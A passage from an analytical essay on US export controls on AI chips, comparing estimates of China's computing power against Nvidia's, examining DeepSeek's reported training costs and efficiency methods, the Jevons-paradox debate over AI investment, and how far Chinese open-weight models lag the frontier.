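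The factor of five probably comes from the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. TrendForce's summary of it gives the same ratio and says it is based on the regulators' own score. Cohen names no source for the 3%, and its implications depend heavily on what it counts. If China makes 3% as many chips as the United States and each is a fifth as powerful, it is adding only 0.6% as much computing power. If the 3% measures computing power, it already accounts for the weaker chips, and China makes something like 15% as many chips as the United States.

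The second reading fits the published estimates much better. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, multiply the number of chips by the power of each. They expect Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's 6 million, with its flagship a seventh as powerful as Nvidia's B300. That gives Huawei about 3.6% of Nvidia's total computing power, which is close to the Council's estimates. So Cohen's 3% most likely already includes the factor of five, and treating the two as separate handicaps would count the same weakness twice.

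Counting chips could still give 3%, but this relies on a much lower estimate of Chinese output than other sources give. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that China could make just 200,000 advanced chips in 2025, about 3% of the 6 million that Somala and Bye estimate for Nvidia a year later. The Wire China contrasted Lutnick's number with a report that SMIC would make more than 700,000 of the Ascend 910C alone. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* put deliveries by all Chinese makers at 1.65 million, about half of them Huawei's.

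The estimates differ partly because analysts count different things. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. But a die must be packaged with high-bandwidth memory to be useful for AI, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026. Epoch expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows.

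Satellite pictures give a rough check on Chinese computing power. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, a study for Epoch, Cottier and Bye (2026) used them to assess a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the cooling units to estimate how much heat these could remove, and therefore how much power the computers could use. Sales records suggested which chips would fill the space. They estimated that the site's computing power equals that of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much.

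| Estimate | What it compares | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen | Output of leading-edge AI chips, China against the US | 3% |
| Council on Foreign Relations | Computing power made, Huawei against Nvidia, 2025, 2026 and 2027 | 5%, 4%, 2% |
| Somala and Bye | Computing power made, Huawei against Nvidia, 2026 | about 4% |
| Somala and Bye | Number of chips made, Huawei against Nvidia, 2026 | 25% |
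| Cottier and Bye | Capacity of one Huawei site against the largest US site | 7% |

The 7% doesn't confirm Cohen's 3%, because it compares the chips installed at two sites, and a country can concentrate its chips in a few places or scatter them. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger. All the other rows leave out the foreign chips that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent. The Russian outlet ServerNews (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts the foreign cloud capacity that China rents at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 each had half the power of an H100, as its flagship does, its whole output that year would equal about 750,000 H100s. China's labs are short of compute, but much less so than its domestic chip production alone would suggest.

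### For and against

The best argument for the controls is what would happen without them. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that if the United States sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. That is consistent with Epoch's figures, which put three million H200s at about four times Huawei's production for the year. Somala and Bye also expect Huawei to stay roughly four years behind Nvidia until 2030, in both the power of its chips and the total it produces, because the controls restrict its access to the machines it needs to improve either.

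The 2022 and 2023 rules caused only part of that lag. The Dutch government had been withholding EUV machines from China since 2019. The later restrictions on memory deserve more credit than they usually get. Epoch estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

The strongest argument against the controls concerns the longer term. They give the US leverage only until China finds another supplier, and they give China a reason to create one. Huawei expected $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, while Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell toward zero. Software may matter as much as revenue. Chinese developers have preferred to train on Nvidia's chips partly because the software for domestic ones is unstable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap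 ahead of the West on compute*. Engineers who can't get Nvidia's chips have to fix those faults, and once they do, Nvidia loses an advantage that it may not regain by selling more chips.

That argument assumes China would have stayed a contented customer, which is doubtful. Beijing set out in 2014 to lead the world in every part of the chip industry by 2030. When Washington let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again, Chinese officials raised security concerns about it and effectively blacklisted another chip Nvidia had designed for China. The controls have probably sped up a plan China would have followed anyway, as Economy said.

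How much this acceleration matters depends on how long the competition lasts. By Epoch's estimates, the controls give the United States a large lead in compute until about 2030, longer than the "few years" Cohen and Lee thought would be decisive. Economy, who takes a longer view, told the Institute that China took more than thirty years to become the leading maker of electric vehicles and that its government persisted throughout.

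## What DeepSeek's cheap models showed about compute and controls

On the Goldman Sachs podcast in November 2024, Cohen warned that a country short of chips can also learn to need fewer of them. "Necessity drives innovation", he said. Without naming a company, he said China was pushing for an "efficiency renaissance" in both its models' energy use and their performance. He called it an impressive research story, but said that China was still behind and that nobody really knew by how much.

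A month later DeepSeek, a Chinese lab owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released a model called V3. On January 20, 2025 it released R1, which works through a problem at length before answering. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On January 27 Nvidia lost more than $600 billion of its market value, as investors reacted to reports that DeepSeek had nearly matched the best American models for less than $6 million.

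### What the $6 million paid for

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with a slower data link that Nvidia sold in China. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.576 million. Many press accounts wrongly attributed this figure to R1. About 96% of the hours went into pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text.

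Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) examined the number in March 2025, in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. He noted that DeepSeek had been open that the number covered the final, successful run. It excludes the hundreds of experiments that came before. Allen also wrote that it excludes the fine-tuning after pretraining, but this is slightly wrong because DeepSeek included about 5,000 hours of fine-tuning.

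R1 was built on V3's base model. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) puts the extra training at 147,000 H800 GPU hours, or $294,000, again excluding preparatory experiments. Adding V3's training cost brings the total to $5.87 million, close to the V3 figure that the press had attributed to R1.

DeepSeek spent far more than that as a company. SemiAnalysis estimated that it had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper GPUs, shared with High-Flyer, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. CSIS cites the firm's estimate that the servers cost $1.63 billion. Nvidia could never legally sell the H100 in China, so DeepSeek would have had a reason to hide any it used. Allen still found it credible that V3 ran on H800s, because so much of its design compensates for a slow data link.

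The fair comparison for $5.6 million is the cost of the final training run of a similar American model, not an American lab's annual budget. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been trained nine to twelve months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars. V3 was several times cheaper, which is impressive but far less than the hundredfold saving some headlines implied.

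### How DeepSeek saved compute

Much of the saving in V3 comes from a design called a mixture of experts. The model has many small sub-networks, and for each token (a word or piece of a word) it runs only a few of them. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, but uses 37 billion for any one token. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, so V3's 14.8 trillion tokens needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Running all 671 billion parameters every time would have taken 18 times as many. (The true saving is smaller, because a model that used all its parameters would also learn more from each token.)

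DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which halves the memory needed to store those numbers and lets the GPU calculate faster. Its engineers scheduled transfers between chips while the chips were calculating, which avoided much of the delay that the H800's slow link would have caused. They also compressed the data a model stores about earlier text, so one GPU can serve more users.

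R1's gains came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. DeepSeek had the model produce 16 answers to each question, and a program could check those for mathematics and code. Each answer's score is its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right, and a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Using the group average saves compute because an older method needs a second large model for the same job. The accuracy of R1-Zero, a first version, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 American mathematics competition during training.

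DeepSeek's cheap models fit the known relation between a model's size and what it costs to train. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to predict about 2.5 million GPU-hours for V3, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported, which makes the reported cost believable. The comparison doesn't show how good a model DeepSeek got for the money, because the paper's formulas don't predict performance.

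### Lee and the Jevons paradox

George Lee gave his view of DeepSeek on another Goldman Sachs podcast on January 29, 2025, two days after Nvidia's shares fell. He had been debating AI spending with Jim Covello, the bank's head of equity research, who doubted that the benefits would justify the cost. The host asked Lee whether DeepSeek had proved Covello right.

Lee thought the opposite. Covello had objected that training infrastructure cost too much and that AI would never get cheap enough for wide business use. DeepSeek's methods and prices suggested that both costs could fall steeply, though Lee stressed that training costs only "may" fall. More companies could then afford training, and cheaper tokens would open up new uses, many of which would need a lot of inference. He therefore expected the infrastructure already built or planned for the next few years to be "well used". He was less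 sure whether spending would need to keep rising three to ten years out.

His argument relies on the Jevons paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. Suppose a company spends $1,000 a month on 100 million tokens at $10 per million, and the price then falls 90%, to $1 per million. The company's bill rises only if it uses more than ten times as many tokens. If it uses five times as many, it spends $500, and if it uses twenty times as many, it spends $2,000.

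Economists measure this by elasticity, which is how strongly demand responds to price. With a constant elasticity of *e*, a 90% price cut multiplies spending by 10 to the power of (*e* − 1), so spending doubles at an elasticity of 1.3 and halves at 0.7. The paradox therefore holds only for goods with an elasticity above 1, and Lee argued from the history of computing that AI is one of them. The same arithmetic applies to chips if the price fell because each token needs less computing. If it fell because sellers cut their margins, any growth in use raises demand for chips.

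Spending has risen, as Lee expected. Kim Posnett, a Goldman Sachs investment banker who joined the podcast, said that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent over $116 billion on capital investment in 2022 and just under $200 billion in 2024. Tom's Hardware put the four companies' spending at about $410 billion for 2025, and the plans that Fortune listed in October 2026 add up to as much as $740 billion for that year. The drop in demand for AI infrastructure that Nvidia's shareholders feared did not happen.

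The capital spending figures are weaker support for the Jevons argument than they look, because they measure what companies buy and not how much they use it. There is some direct evidence of use. CSIS reports that Amazon's rental prices for H100s rose after DeepSeek's release, and *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day. But Amodei explains the spending differently. He says labs put every efficiency gain into training smarter models because a smarter model is worth so much. If so, investment would have grown even if nobody had bought more of the old, cheap tokens. Both mechanisms are probably at work, and the spending totals can't separate them. The evidence of use also predates the period Lee was unsure about, which begins in 2028.

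The podcast covered costs and investment. Posnett set aside the "global race for AI supremacy" as a separate conversation, and neither she nor Lee discussed export controls.

### Did the controls make DeepSeek efficient?

On the day Lee was speaking, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls may have sped up China's progress. It reasoned that engineers with nearly unlimited chips have little reason to use them efficiently, while DeepSeek's engineers could not reach the top by adding more GPUs, so they had to find better methods. Once China can make its own leading-edge chips, which Brookings considered inevitable, it will have these methods too.

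The Foundation for American Innovation replied the next day in *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025), arguing that the controls had barely begun to work. DeepSeek had trained on chips it could buy legally until October 2023, and the controls would hurt more as Nvidia's newer chips pulled ahead and Chinese stockpiles aged. The foundation accepted that scarcity had forced DeepSeek to look for tricks, but said nobody thinks Meta or OpenAI would do better with 90% less computing power.

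Allen's reply at CSIS was the most detailed. He wrote that every leading lab was already trying to improve efficiency because it saves money, and that DeepSeek's parent company was obsessed with it before there were any controls. He also argued that the Brookings position doesn't account for how far China might have got with more chips. Because Nvidia could sell every GPU that TSMC made, each one that didn't go to China went to another customer, usually an American one. Allen quoted DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said in July 2024 that money had never been the problem, but "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Liang also said the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times the computing power for the same result.

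Liang's testimony is good evidence that chips were scarce, which Brookings accepts. The disagreement is over how scarcity affected the pace of research, and settling it would take evidence of how fast labs progressed. If scarcity drives efficiency, the compute that Chinese labs need for a given level of performance should have fallen faster after October 2022 than before, and faster than in the United States. The decline should also slow when they get more chips. If compute is the real limit, labs that get more chips should release better models sooner.

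Only a rough version of the first test is possible. CSIS cites an Epoch AI estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result threefold each year. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $30 million to train, V3 was about five times cheaper. DeepSeek trained V3 roughly seven to ten months after Anthropic trained Sonnet. At the estimated rate, better algorithms would have made training 1.9 to 2.5 times cheaper over that period, which leaves a factor of between two and three unexplained. DeepSeek may have been ahead of the trend by that much, or V3 may have been a weaker model, as Amodei argued. (Amodei's company competes with DeepSeek, and he supports the controls.) These estimates are too rough to show that scarcity had no effect, but they rule out a very large one.

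Distillation, which means training one model on the output of another, makes DeepSeek's saving even harder to calculate. OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. Allen thinks the evidence is quite strong, because early DeepSeek models often identified themselves as ChatGPT. But the web is full of ChatGPT's output, and a lab could pick that up by accident. If DeepSeek did distill OpenAI's models, some of its saving depended on computing that an American company had paid for.

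Even if Brookings is right about research, the controls could still have left China worse off. A lab's capability depends on its efficiency multiplied by its compute. A lab that becomes 50% more efficient because it has only a quarter of the chips ends up with 1.5 × 0.25, or about 38%, of the capability it would otherwise have had. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American labs could apply them to far more hardware. Both points make Allen's side the stronger one on the controls so far, though Fortune (2025) reported that he thought it unrealistic to expect an American lead of more than a year or two, "even with extremely aggressive export controls".

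### Cohen's Blackwell forecast

In February 2026 Cohen predicted that some of China's apparent advantages would prove temporary. Western labs had been slow to move from Nvidia's Hopper chips to the newer Blackwell generation. He wrote that Blackwell would allow them to do larger training runs, and that the scaling laws, by which models improve as developers add compute and data, were "likely to reassert themselves". He expected most of the gains to go to Western labs, "potentially leaving China further behind".

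Ten months later the gap had not widened. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the day each major open-weight model became available with the first day a public proprietary model had reached the same score on a common index.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 130 |
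| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | 175 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days by December 3, 2026, but any model's lag grows until its developer releases a better one, so lags are best compared at release. By that measure, the best Chinese open models are about half as far behind the frontier as R1 was. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds a somewhat longer lag of about four months, using other measures. Cloutier and colleagues, who write for SemiAnalysis, add that almost nobody used R1 for valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and another recent open model, GLM 5.3, can do many of the coding tasks that have made Anthropic its money.

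Raschka compares open models with proprietary ones. This works as a proxy for comparing China with the United States because China's leading labs mostly publish their weights. If a Chinese lab has kept a better model private, the true gap is smaller than the comparison suggests. Raschka also notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models.

The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. Mozilla measures models by the length of task they can complete, and estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months means closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. If the doubling time fell to four months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.1 times as long.

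Cohen hedged his forecast, which assumed that Western labs would have the best chips and Chinese labs would not. That assumption is weaker now because Chinese companies rent a great deal of foreign computing power. Blackwell may therefore have made a difference even though the gap has held steady.

A more basic objection comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have contributed more than compute to the growth in models' abilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, at most about 30 times what V3 took. If frontier models don't need enormous training runs, access to Blackwell gives Western labs less of an advantage than Cohen supposed.

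Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to find out which algorithms work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the speed of software progress as proportional to research labor raised to the power of 0.55, multiplied by research compute raised to the power of 0.45. In this model, a lab with a tenth of its rival's compute and equal labor would progress at 35% of the speed, and would need nearly seven times the labor to keep up. The exponents are assumptions, and a lab that can copy published methods doesn't have to run every experiment itself. But the model explains how a chip shortage could hold Chinese labs back even when no single training run is very large.

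DeepSeek is becoming less dependent on Nvidia for inference. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the company has released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's processors. DeepSeek's own data, in 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), show a typical wait of 0.28 seconds for the first token and then about 138 tokens a second, and the company says the system already serves users on a large scale. DeepSeek also reports 929,600 input tokens a second per chip, but 97% of that input is text the system had already processed and saved. Counting only new text, the rate is about 26,000.

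Brookings warned about this combination of efficient methods and Chinese chips, though so far it covers only inference. Training a leading model is harder because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks, and DeepSeek's announcement doesn't show that Huawei's chips can do it.
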